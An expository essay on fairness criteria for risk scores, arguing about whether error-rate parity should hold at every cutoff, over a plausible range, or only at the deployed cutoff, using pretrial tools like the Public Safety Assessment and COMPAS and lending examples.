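Parity at every cutoff is most attractive when nobody knows how people will use a score. The guidelines for the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, advise against using it to recommend detention, but Bao and colleagues report that Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for the highest scores after adopting the tool in 2015. They also cite a study in which "high-risk" meant anything from a 10% to a 42% chance of rearrest, depending on the tool. A score with no gap at any cutoff would satisfy equalized odds in all these uses, and nobody could make it look fairer by choosing which cutoff to test.

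Requiring equal error rates at every cutoff is hard to justify if most of the cutoffs will never be used. A lender that needs an 85% chance of repayment gains nothing from equal error rates at a cutoff of 20%. Training for parity everywhere can also reduce accuracy substantially, as it did in the COMPAS experiments, and it rules out a calibrated score when base rates differ. A doctor who uses one cutoff for all patients may reasonably care more about calibration, because a score of 30% should mean the same risk for everyone.

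Comparing groups only over a plausible range of cutoffs excludes the irrelevant ones. If a default costs a lender between three and seven times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even cutoff lies between a 75% and an 87.5% chance of repayment. Requiring equal TPRs and FPRs still conflicts with calibration, even over a range this narrow. If the groups had equal rates at every cutoff in the range, any narrow band of scores within it, such as around 80%, would contain the same share of each group's positives and the same share of each group's negatives. The group with the higher base rate would then have a higher proportion of positives in that band, so 80% could not be the correct score for both groups.

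The only exception is when nobody's score falls within the range. Reich and Vijaykumar propose this for a lender whose exact cutoff is unknown. Their adjusted method moves everyone's score above or below the range, which makes the score less accurate. Error rates are then equal across groups at every cutoff in the range, but only because moving the cutoff within it no longer changes anyone's decision. A lender that wants those changes to affect decisions has to give up either calibration or exact parity.

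Good results across a range of cutoffs can also come from several models rather than one. The training method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reduced the measured disparity on COMPAS at cutoffs from 0.2 to 0.9, but each cutoff had its own separately trained model. A company that kept one model and moved its cutoff could not rely on that result.

Requiring parity only at the deployed cutoff focuses effort on the decisions that affect people, and it can sometimes coexist with calibration. But parity may be lost if the cutoff changes. In the reconciled score example, raising the cutoff from 60% to 70% would leave 57 approvals in group a and none in group b. There also isn't always a single deployed cutoff. Judges can usually override a tool's recommendation, and Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that judges may do so more often for Black defendants. An audit at the official cutoff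 would then assess the tool's recommendations but not the judges' decisions.

The best requirement therefore depends on who controls the cutoff. A lender that sets its own cutoff can test for gaps at that cutoff and test again before changing it. A company whose customers choose their own cutoffs should report the gaps over the range those customers might use, and explain any large gap before deciding whether to remove it. Requiring parity at every cutoff makes sense only when almost any cutoff might realistically be used and equal error rates matter more than calibration.
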